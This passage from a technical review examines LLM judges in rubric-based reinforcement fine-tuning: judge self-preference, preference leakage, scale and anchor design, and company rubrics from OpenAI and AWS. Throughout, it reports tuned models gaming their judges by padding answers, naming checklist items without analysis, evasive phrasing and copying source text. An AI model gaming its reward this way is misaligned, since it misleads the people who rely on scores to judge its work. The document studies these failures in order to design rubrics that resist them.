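Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, rated single summaries from 1 to 5, and guessed which ones it had written.

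The researchers had no human ratings of quality, but they could detect bias by comparing the judges' scores. When two judges agree, and GPT-4 gives its own summaries a preference score of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 gives its own a score of 0.3. For each pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1, so each judge favored its own summaries more than the other judge did.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose in proportion. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Swapping the authorship labels on the summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one dataset,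 but had no clear effect on the other. The researchers say the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

A rubric judge usually receives one answer at a time, which makes it harder for the judge to recognise its own work. When models were shown single summaries, only GPT-4 could recognise its own with much accuracy, and Llama 2 gave summaries from all sources similar ratings. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which tested a larger and more varied set of models, found no general self-preference.

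### Self-preference on rubric criteria

The most relevant test comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used 12 models both to write answers and to judge them criterion by criterion. To separate self-preference from general leniency, they looked only at criteria that an answer had failed:

**self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge credits ÷ share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it credits**

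A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A second version, the family ratio, replaces the judge's own answers with those of its relatives.

Two of the benchmarks, IFEval and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, have criteria that code can check, so the researchers knew which answers had failed. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be conclusive. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 as judge wrongly marked as passed 38.0% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of 20.

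For HealthBench's medical criteria, the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Own failed criteria credited | Unrelated models' failed criteria credited | Self-preference ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.0% | 34.5% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
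| Qwen3 30B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The judges differ far more in general leniency than in how they treat models from their own family. Qwen3 30B was about 12 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give unrelated models credit for criteria they had failed, but it was only about 5% more lenient with its own family than with unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own family.

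These ratios may be too low, because each judge's family had a vote in the reference. When Pombal and colleagues removed that vote, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while Qwen3 30B's stayed at 1.06. The study didn't include any of the nine judges on OpenAI's list, so the GPT-5 figures are only a rough guide to those judges.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would raise its ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on criteria that both had failed. GPT-5 still credited its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's on HealthBench and 5.45 times as often on LiveCodeBench.

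Judges showed significantly less self-preference on IFEval when they judged one criterion at a time than when they chose between two whole answers. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose from 0.98 to 1.63.

### Familiar text or shared errors

A judge might favour familiar text without recognising it as its own. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Pombal and colleagues took the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity for each of nine open-weight judges, and compared the judge's own answers with other models' answers. If familiarity explained all of the self-preference, the ratio between the two groups should have been about 1. It was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, where there was little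 self-preference to explain, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench.

Recognition fitted the programming results better. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On HealthBench the two figures were 1.01 and 0.78, so the judge also graded responses more generously when it recognised them as its own, but it hardly favoured them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models and found that response style and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training both affect it.

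Shared errors could also explain much of the programming result. A model that misreads a problem may write a program for the wrong task, then misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

One study found that judges from different families share errors. It used criteria that every model had failed, so that the right verdict was always "not met", and measured how far five judges from different families agreed beyond chance. Agreement was 0.31 for 60 IFEval criteria and 0.15 for 1,850 programming tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since any "met" verdict was a mistake, the judges must have passed some of the same failures.

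Using a judge from another company, or a vote among several judges, therefore removes only part of the problem. A majority vote of the five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. These figures cover only judges from different families, so we can't use them to measure how much more the errors overlap within a family than between families.

### Preference leakage

Models can also become related when one writes training data for the other. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a setup in which one model generates data, a student model trains on it, and a judge scores the student's answers. Leakage occurs when a judge related to the data generator scores the student higher than an unrelated judge of similar ability would. According to Pombal and colleagues, the experiments found that judges can favour students trained on data the judges had generated.

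This can happen within a family if a company trains its small models on its large models' answers. It can also happen across companies if, for example, an open-weight model was trained on GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o, as the judge, might then give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. A customer usually can't find out what data a model was trained on, so choosing a judge from another company is only a partial precaution.

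### When self-preference affects training

A judge's self-preference doesn't automatically change what the tuned model learns, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers from the same model. If the judge adds 0.05 to the scores of all eight answers in a group because they all sound like its own, the group mean also rises by 0.05 and the advantages don't change. The customer still gets an inflated score.

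The bias affects training when it favours some answers in the group over others. Suppose that two of eight otherwise equal answers contain a false claim that the judge would also make, and that they score 0.10 higher for it. Each gets an advantage of +1.73, as the two padded answers did in the earlier example, and training makes the false claim more common. The same would happen if two answers sounded more like the judge's writing than the rest did.

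This suggests that shared errors may harm training more than a judge's general preference for its family's style, since most answers in a group would have that style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train any models to test this.

### A model that grades its own answers

Ye and colleagues tested an extreme version of the pairing. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of HealthBench's easier conversations, and the current version of the model graded its own answers throughout. As a comparison, they trained it with a fixed copy of the original Qwen3-32B as judge. GPT-4.1 then scored both on 1,000 harder conversations:

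| Model | Score from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 0.147 |
| Trained with the fixed copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, two settings | 0.486 and 0.500 |

The gains were still clear when a judge from another company did the grading. The model also didn't become a worse judge as it trained. Its macro-F1 agreement with physicians' gradings was 0.670 before the run with the fixed copy and 0.675 after it. This stability may have depended on the rubrics, which physicians had written separately for each conversation. The model also judged each criterion in a separate call.

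But GPT-4.1 scored the answers with the same kind of rubric used in training. Its scores confirm that the model satisfied more criteria, but they don't measure whether users would prefer the answers. The answers grew longer, and their scores for communication quality fell.

Both training judges were versions of Qwen3-32B, so the experiment compares a judge that changes with one that stays fixed. It doesn't show whether a judge from another family would have done better or worse.

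Before training, Ye and colleagues also had three judges score Qwen3-32B's answers to the harder conversations. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288, Kimi K2 gave them 0.250, and GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. Qwen3-32B's score is nearly double GPT-4.1's, but most of that gap doesn't seem to come from self-preference, because Kimi K2, which comes from another company, also scored the answers well above GPT-4.1. The gap between Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 is about 73% of the gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1. The rest could be self-preference, or it could arise because Kimi K2 agrees with physicians slightly better than Qwen3-32B does.

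### Research plans and a frozen copy

Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence from human evaluators. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Other models had extracted a research goal, ten criteria and a reference solution from each of several thousand papers. The judge received the criteria and the reference solution, while the tuned model received only the goal.

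The researchers found that models they could run themselves were often too lenient as judges, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. This made the judge stricter and brought its scores closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's. They also penalised plans longer than 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the tuned and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the tuned model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. But the tuned model won only 43.7% of comparisons on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan, and 36.4% on feasibility.

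This improvement came from the step-100 version of the model, which Goel and colleagues chose partly using scores from an outside judge, Claude 4 Sonnet. The frozen Qwen judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but Claude's stopped tracking them after about step 120. Later plans included more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was inflating the Qwen judge's scores. The Qwen judge also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient.

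That disagreement seems to come from a blind spot shared by the tuned model and its judge. The experts' low feasibility ratings support Claude's assessment.

Goel and colleagues also trained separate models on medical papers and on preprints from several sciences. Instead of experts, three outside models compared the plans, following guidelines similar to the experts'. This is how often each preferred the tuned model's plan:

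| Subject | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Preprints | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude preferred the original model's plans by a wide margin in two of the three subjects. When the same three judges graded by rubric, the tuned models' average scores were 12% to 22% higher than the original's. So whether outside judges found gains depends on the judge and on whether it used the rubric.

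Goel and colleagues also made a limited comparison between families, using the same Qwen judge to train Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model of similar size. By Claude's scores, Qwen3-4B peaked at step 200 and Gemma at step 100, whereas Qwen3-4B should have peaked first if sharing a family with the judge sped up hacking. Claude preferred the tuned model's plans to the untrained model's 66.9% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. These results show no sign of a strong family effect, although the two models differ in many other ways.

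### What Qwen3-30B-A3B's error rate means

Qwen3-30B-A3B was by far the most lenient judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested before training, with false positives in 37.1% of medical judgments. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model from the same family. A bias toward that family is one possible explanation for the leniency, though not the only one.

Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that most of the leniency probably has nothing to do with family. On medical criteria, their Qwen3 30B judge was only about 1.05 times as lenient toward models from its own family as toward unrelated models. If the same ratio applied here, the judge would still have wrongly credited about 35% of the medical criteria on an unrelated model's answers. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different rubrics and prompts.

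Mahmoud and colleagues also never used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge in training. The hacking they measured came from Qwen models trained with OpenAI judges, so using a judge from a different family doesn't prevent it. A related judge doesn't necessarily ruin training either, since Goel and colleagues got useful plans by using a stricter prompt with a closely related version of the judge that did so badly here.

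For now, a customer should probably choose the judge that gives the fewest false positives on their own task and treat model family as a secondary concern, because a strict judge from the tuned model's family is likely to be safer than a lenient one from another family.

### Separating family from ability

To find out whether using a judge from the model's own family makes hacking worse, researchers would need to train models from two families, each with judges from both. Comparing one related judge with one unrelated judge isn't enough, because one may be a better judge regardless of family.

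For each run, they could measure the hacking gap, meaning the rise in the training judge's score minus the rise in scores from an outside panel. The panel should contain neither family, and human experts should check a sample. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Tuned model | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Llama | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The family effect is the average gap in the related pairs minus the average gap in the unrelated pairs:

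**(0.20 + 0.18) ÷ 2 − (0.22 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.02**

Each judge and each tuned model appears once on each side of the subtraction, so the result isn't distorted if one judge is generally lenient or one model generally quick to hack. Testing only the Qwen model would have made the related judge look slightly safer, while testing only the Llama model would have made it look much worse.

The calculation assumes that leniency adds about the same amount to the gap for both models. To make that more likely, the researchers could choose judges with similar false positive rates on answers from a third family. They would also need to repeat each run several times, since an effect of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

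To help identify the cause, researchers could also have an unrelated model paraphrase each answer before the judge sees it, keeping the claims but changing the style. If the family effect disappears, the judge was probably responding to familiar wording. If it remains, shared errors or a shared idea of what to include are more likely causes. The researchers could then rewrite the criteria to state the correct facts, which should remove much of the effect of shared errors.

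A hosted version of the experiment could run on Bedrock, which lets customers tune both Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. A Lambda function would call the judge. Tuning each model against a judge from each family would take four training jobs, before any repeats.

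## How rubric wording, score anchors and granularity affect exploitation

A customer who can't change the judge can still change its instructions. A judge's biases can affect the score only where the rubric leaves it something to decide. Most experiments on rubric design measure how well a judge agrees with people on a fixed set of answers, which doesn't show how easily a tuned model would exploit the rubric. Only a few studies trained models to find out, and none of their controlled comparisons ran on a hosted service.

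### Vague and observable wording

If a criterion is vague, such as "the answer is helpful", a judge can count tone, length and confidence as help. With an observable criterion, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours", the judge only has to check whether the answer makes that recommendation.

Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with the same four criteria for every prompt: answers should be correct, complete, concise and practically useful. It did worse than models trained with rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers think the generic criteria did not cover what particular questions required or how answers to them usually fail.

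This comparison doesn't isolate vagueness, because the prompt-specific rubrics also contained facts from the reference answers. A second experiment suggests that those facts matter a lot. These are the tuned models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| No reference answer or rubric | 23.9 |
| The reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
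| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A rubric written without the reference answer was hardly better than giving the judge that answer. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from stating the right content rather than from using a checklist.

Gunjal and colleagues' results also show why judge agreement and training results need separate tests. With a rubric, judges of every size got better at scoring a clinician-approved answer above a deliberately worsened copy. But when the researchers trained with different judges, the rubric raised the tuned model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 with a 7B Qwen judge and only from 24.9 to 25.0 with a 14B one. They didn't measure hacking in either test.

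Criteria worded in observable terms have their own weakness, because the easiest thing for a judge to observe is whether an answer mentions something. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two edits to untrained models' answers: naming a checklist item without analysing it, and adding real content that no criterion requested. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward 32% as much as adding content did. In science, naming an item had no detectable effect on reward, and 195 of 300 such edits left it unchanged. The science criteria asked for work such as deriving a threshold energy, and an answer can't meet such a criterion just by mentioning the threshold energy.

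A criterion is therefore safer if it specifies the work required, with verbs like "calculates" or "explains why", than if it uses "mentions" or "addresses". But the science model still lost 11.2 points on a separate measure of appropriateness, because it learned to add correct material that nobody had asked for. A precise criterion also leaves the rest of the answer unscored. In an example from *RubricArmor*, a rubric that checks only the name of a capital gives full reward to an answer that gets the capital right but another fact wrong.

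### One rating or many verdicts

In the explicit version of their reward, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one essential criterion, two optional ones and one pitfall, an answer that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.60. In the implicit version, the judge receives the labels and gives one overall rating, so the missing point can outweigh everything the answer gets right.

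The implicit version did best overall, but the study can't show whether resistance to hacking was the reason. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more direct evidence by training Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with different ways of turning the criteria into a reward. Appropriateness is again the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, and coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. The model that scored both came from a different family than the training judge.

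| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same wording, in groups that count only if every criterion holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

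A failure clause names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

Adding up separate verdicts did the most damage, and the damage came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Changing the weights in the sum didn't help, and appropriateness ended at 25.3.

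The paper's explanation is that a sum gives the same reward for an easy criterion as for a hard one of equal weight. Grouping changes this. Suppose a group has three independent criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. The chance of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. Raising the rate for an easy criterion by one percentage point adds 0.18 percentage points to that chance. The same increase for the hard criterion adds 0.81, so the model gains more than four times as much from improving on it.

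Grouping also removed the reward for naming an item without analysing it, which went from the 7.3 points mentioned earlier to −0.3.

This complicates the usual advice to split compound criteria. Splitting "recommends stopping ibuprofen and explains the risk to the kidneys" makes it harder for a lenient judge to credit an answer for an explanation it doesn't give. But if the rubric adds the two verdicts, an answer that only recommends stopping ibuprofen still earns half the credit. Multiplying the verdicts avoids that.

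None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. After training with the rewritten groups, answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, because the rubric still added up the groups' scores. The results also varied by subject. In science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while a single overall rating and groups in the original wording each recovered at most 3.2.

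A single overall rating also leaves no record of which criteria the judge credited, so a customer can't compare the judge's verdicts on each criterion with those of a stronger judge. Asking for separate verdicts on a sample of answers would provide some of this information.

### OpenAI's smooth scores and Amazon's pass/fail verdicts

OpenAI and AWS seem to give contradictory advice on scales. OpenAI tells customers to "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually gives the training process information about which changes help. AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge* (April 2026) recommends Boolean (pass/fail) scoring for rubric judges, on the grounds that it is more reliable and less variable than a scale from 1 to 10, but gives no data for this.

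Neither company strictly follows its own advice. OpenAI's sample judge prompt allows only 1, 0.5 and 0, and Amazon's example uses a scale from 1 to 5. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* describes an evaluation model that can score each criterion either way.

A pass/fail cutoff limits which answers' scores a bias can change, though it doesn't make the bias smaller. Suppose a judge's underlying rating of each answer is between 0 and 1, and a warm closing line raises it by 0.05. If the judge outputs that rating as the score, and two of eight equally good answers have the line, those two get a normalized advantage of +1.73, however good or bad the answers are.

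If the judge instead passes anything at 0.75 or above, the closing line matters only when the plain answers score between 0.70 and 0.75. Then the two friendly answers pass, the other six fail, and the friendly answers' advantage is again +1.73. Outside that range, all eight get the same verdict and there is no update. If groups were spread evenly over the scale, the closing line would affect 5% of them instead of nearly all.

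The cutoff hides real progress in the same way, since an answer that improves from 0.30 to 0.60 still fails. As training moves more answers towards the cutoff, the bias can change more verdicts.

### Experiments on the number of levels

The evidence on agreement doesn't clearly favour finer or coarser scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people and models score the same 150 items on three scales, and agreement between them was highest on the 0 to 5 scale. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a model that carries out research tasks, found that strong judges agreed less on "partially satisfied" than on the other verdicts, both with each other and with human experts. The model's developers therefore gave credit only for criteria that an answer fully satisfied.

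*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) recommends at least three grades per criterion, because a pass or fail doesn't show how well an answer met it. In tests on mathematics and science answers, three grades revealed changes in the underlying scores that pass/fail verdicts hid. But Cole's statistical model didn't fit HealthBench, and the study is about measurement, not training.

A customer using a Lambda function can follow both recommendations. The judge can return "fully", "partly" or "not met", and the function can log all three as metrics but reward only "fully". The customer can then see partial progress in the log without rewarding it.

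Long scales provide less detail than they appear to. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers using five scoring formats. A scale from 0 to 100 carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. A single pass/fail verdict left several answers tied for the best score on 77% to 78% of prompts. When the scores were used to select training data for 66 models, the choice of format made no detectable difference to the results. However, those models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the judge than reinforcement fine-tuning does.

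In the closest reinforcement training test, shown in the table above, giving each group of criteria four levels of credit instead of two changed appropriateness from 36.8 to 36.3, well within the variation between repeat runs. For a rubric like that one, the scale seems to matter much less than whether the rubric adds up separate criteria.

A smooth score doesn't guarantee a useful signal. OpenAI's first two graders for the medical task were both smooth, but the reward stagnated with one and the model exploited the other.

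### How several pass/fail criteria combine

OpenAI's advice is mostly about the final reward, while Amazon's is about each judgment that goes into it. A customer can follow both by averaging several pass/fail verdicts. Ten equally weighted criteria give 11 possible rewards, about as many levels as Gondara and colleagues found in a 100-point scale, and each point has a stated reason.

Using several criteria also makes ties less common. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing a single criterion, all the answers in a group of eight get the same verdict 43% of the time. With ten such criteria, the answers would tie on every criterion in only about 0.02% of groups if the criteria were independent. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its criteria into one group, all the answers received the same reward in about two-thirds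 of the groups of sampled answers.

Tied rubric scores can do harm as well as waste effort. *OPD Before RL* points out that when several answers all get full marks on the rubric, a length penalty can still give them different rewards. The model would then train on length alone, as in the earlier example of eight answers that all scored zero.

Averaging over several criteria also reduces random errors. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion 10% of the time. An answer that meets no criteria then gets an average undeserved reward of 0.10, whether the rubric has one criterion or ten. With ten, however, the standard deviation falls from 0.30 to about 0.09 if the errors are independent. If the same confident tone sways all ten verdicts, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

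Gunjal and colleagues found some benefit from longer rubrics. Training with only the essential criteria gave a HealthBench score of 34.9, compared with 37.2 for the full rubric. Removing the importance labels from the full rubric raised the score to 38.8. But HealthBench itself rewards coverage, so these scores might not reflect the loss of appropriateness that adding up criteria can cause.

The order of the criteria may matter when a judge grades them all in one call. Zhang and colleagues' small judge was especially lenient on criteria at the beginning and in the middle of the list. A `score_model` prompt keeps the same order for the whole job, so the model being trained could learn to exploit leniency on the same criteria. A Lambda function could shuffle the list before each call, which would turn much of this bias into noise.

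### Anchors with and without examples

A score anchor describes what earns a particular score. Without anchors, the judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and a pleasant tone may be enough to earn the higher score. The implicit version in Gunjal and colleagues' study had no anchors for its 1-to-10 scale, although the list of criteria gave the judge some guidance. Its prompt included a sample reply with a rating of 7 to show the format, while the prompts for the versions without a rubric used 8. Even a sample rating could pull a judge's ratings towards it.

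Words such as "good" and "excellent" add little to a score anchor. An anchor is more useful if someone could point to the part of the answer that decides the score. An example can settle cases the description leaves open, but it can also introduce a mistake that the judge repeats in every call.

OpenAI recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers, and checking that the judge ranks known answers in the right order. This test should include answers that exploit the rubric, because a judge can rank ordinary answers correctly and still put a padded one first.

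Controlled experiments on anchor wording are hard to find, and those on scales are inconclusive. The best available evidence comes from rubrics that companies have published.

### OpenAI's second medical grader

After the padding problem, OpenAI rewrote its judge prompt with six levels, a formula and seven worked examples. It ran this version on its hosted service. One example has "acute pancreatitis" as the reference and "pancreatitis" as the answer. The prompt places the answer at level 2, worth 0.85, gives it a lexical similarity of 0.78 and calculates:

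**0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.843**

But the same prompt deducts 0.05 when the answer omits a critical modifier, and it lists "acute" as one. The score should be 0.793 under that rule. A judge that follows the rule and one that copies the example will differ by 0.05, and a single judge might do either on different calls.

The similarity is wrong as well. The prompt asks for a normalised Levenshtein similarity, which is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. `score_model` can't run code, so the judge has to estimate it. These are four of the worked examples, compared with the result of applying all the rules exactly:

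| Reference and answer | Similarity in prompt | Exact similarity | Score in prompt | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acute pancreatitis / pancreatitis | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| valproate / valproic acid | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| riboflavin / riboflavin deficiency | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| beta-thalassemia major / beta-thalassemia minor | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.488 | 0.496 |

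The errors are small because similarity makes up only 10% of the score, but they can still determine an update when the answers' scores are otherwise tied.

The anchors contain a more serious conflict. Level 2 covers answers that differ only in a "benign modifier", such as "acute" or "left", but the penalty list includes both words as critical. Suppose the reference is "left hemiparesis" (weakness of the left side of the body) and the model answers "right hemiparesis". A judge following the level description would score the answer about 0.79, even though it names the wrong side.

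The examples in the prompt settle some ambiguous cases. Crohn disease and ulcerative colitis are both inflammatory bowel diseases, so a judge might reasonably place the pair at level 3 (same family) or level 4 (same organ system). The prompt gives the pair as an example of level 4, which removes a possible score difference of 0.135.

The seven examples do less to address the problem that led to the rewrite. OpenAI says it added contrasting examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, but none of them shows an answer padded with doses or extra drugs. In the only example that simply adds a word to the reference, "riboflavin" becomes "riboflavin deficiency", which still earns 0.825 even though it changes a vitamin into a disease.

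A customer could do the arithmetic in code. The judge would return only the value of the level, and a Python grader would calculate the similarity and check for missing modifiers. OpenAI's Python graders include rapidfuzz, a library that measures edit distance. A multigrader could combine the results. This would remove the arithmetic errors, but the customer would still have to decide whether "left" is a benign detail.

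### Amazon's contract-review rubric

AWS describes a job that tuned Nova 2 Lite to comment on risks in contracts for a company in the legal industry. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each comment three scores from 1 to 5, for how well it was grounded in the contract, how consistent it was with the reference guidelines and how actionable it was. The reward was the average of these scores over all comments.

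The published anchors for grounding combine a factual test with a matter of opinion. A comment that doesn't quote the contract gets a 1, which code could check by searching for the quotation. The higher scores depend on adjectives, with a 4 for a "valid and relevant" issue and a 5 for a "highly relevant, valid, and notable" one. A comment could plausibly move from a 4 to a 5 by sounding more urgent.

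Averaging over comments could instead reward a model for making fewer and safer comments. This is an inference from the formula, and AWS doesn't report that it happened. Suppose lawyers have marked five risks in a contract. The comment scores below are invented.

| Review | Average comment score | Share of risks found | Share of comments that match a risk | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
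| Five comments, one per risk | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One comment on the most obvious risk | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Twenty comments, five of which match the risks | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

AWS's formula ranks the single comment first, even though it misses four risks. Rewarding only the share of risks found would fix that but would let the model flood the contract with comments. Multiplying the two shares penalises both missed risks and excess comments. The company's data included lawyers' comments, so it could have used a reward like this. However, the model would lose credit for finding a real risk that the lawyers had missed.

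The published results can't show whether the model became too cautious. It scored 4.33 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but AWS counted only the best comment each model produced for each contract, so a missed risk wouldn't lower the score. AWS also says performance stayed strong under a modified judge prompt, but gives no figures. Counting comments per contract before and after training would be a simple check for excessive caution.

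The scoring scale also affects error handling. AWS advises returning a "neutral" reward of 0.5 when a judge call fails. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is below the lowest possible score, unless the reward function rescales the scores first.

### Rewriting a vague rubric

Suppose an electronics shop tunes a model to answer customers, and its whole rubric is "Rate how helpful and professional the reply is, from 1 to 10." A customer asks to return headphones bought 40 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days and covers faults for two years. The model produces four replies:

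- **Direct:** "The 30-day return window has closed, so we can't take the headphones back. If they're faulty, the two-year warranty covers them. Send us a photo and we'll email a label."
- **Polished:** "Thank you so much for reaching out! Our return window and warranty are there to protect you, and we're committed to finding the right next step."
- **Evasive:** "You may still be able to return them, depending on the return window. If they're faulty, the two-year warranty covers them. Send us a photo and we'll email a label."
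- **Padded:** the direct reply, followed by 400 words of the shop's returns policy.

The scores for version 1 are invented and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Version 2 assumes a lenient judge, and the later versions assume one that applies the criteria correctly.

| Version of the rubric | Direct | Polished | Evasive | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One rating for helpfulness and professionalism | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
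| 2. Addresses the return window, the warranty and the next step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3. States the right decision, the warranty cover and how to claim | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4. Decision multiplied by the average of the other two | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5. The same, with a limit of 80 words | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Version 2 replaces the rating with three pass/fail criteria. Courtesy and length no longer raise the score directly, but a reply can pass by mentioning each topic, as the polished one does.

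Version 3 closes that loophole by stating the facts. The facts differ from prompt to prompt, so the shop stores them in the training file and the template inserts them. The model now learns any error in the file. The evasive reply also gets two-thirds of the credit without answering the customer's question.

In version 4, a reply that gets the decision wrong receives no reward, which weakens the signal early in training. If the model gets the decision right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight replies contain no correct decision and produce no update. The shop could base 20% of the reward on the other two criteria alone, but the evasive reply would then receive 0.20.

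Version 5 multiplies the score by the length factor described earlier, which is 80 ÷ 430 for the padded reply. This removes most of the reward for pasting in the policy, but a penalty can push a model towards another trick. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using simple measures of word overlap as rewards. Adding a format penalty meant to prevent gaming raised the rate of copying from the documents to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the output. Those rewards didn't come from a judge, but the shop should still check whether the model has replaced padding with another trick.

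The shop could then add the evasive reply to the judge's prompt as an example that fails the decision criterion, in case a lenient judge accepts "depending on the return window" as an answer. The model might still find another evasive phrase that the example doesn't resemble. Sampling replies from later checkpoints and adding new failures to the judge's test set would help catch it. Even then, a short, otherwise correct reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer would score 1.00, because no criterion forbids false promises.

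## When the rubric leaves faults unpenalised

A reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer can get full marks from a judge that applies the rubric correctly, if no criterion mentions false promises. Rubrics often have such gaps because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could go wrong. None of the training runs in this section used a hosted training service.

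### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training judges. They compared the final tuned model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The three models on the reference panel preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

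When they judged without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
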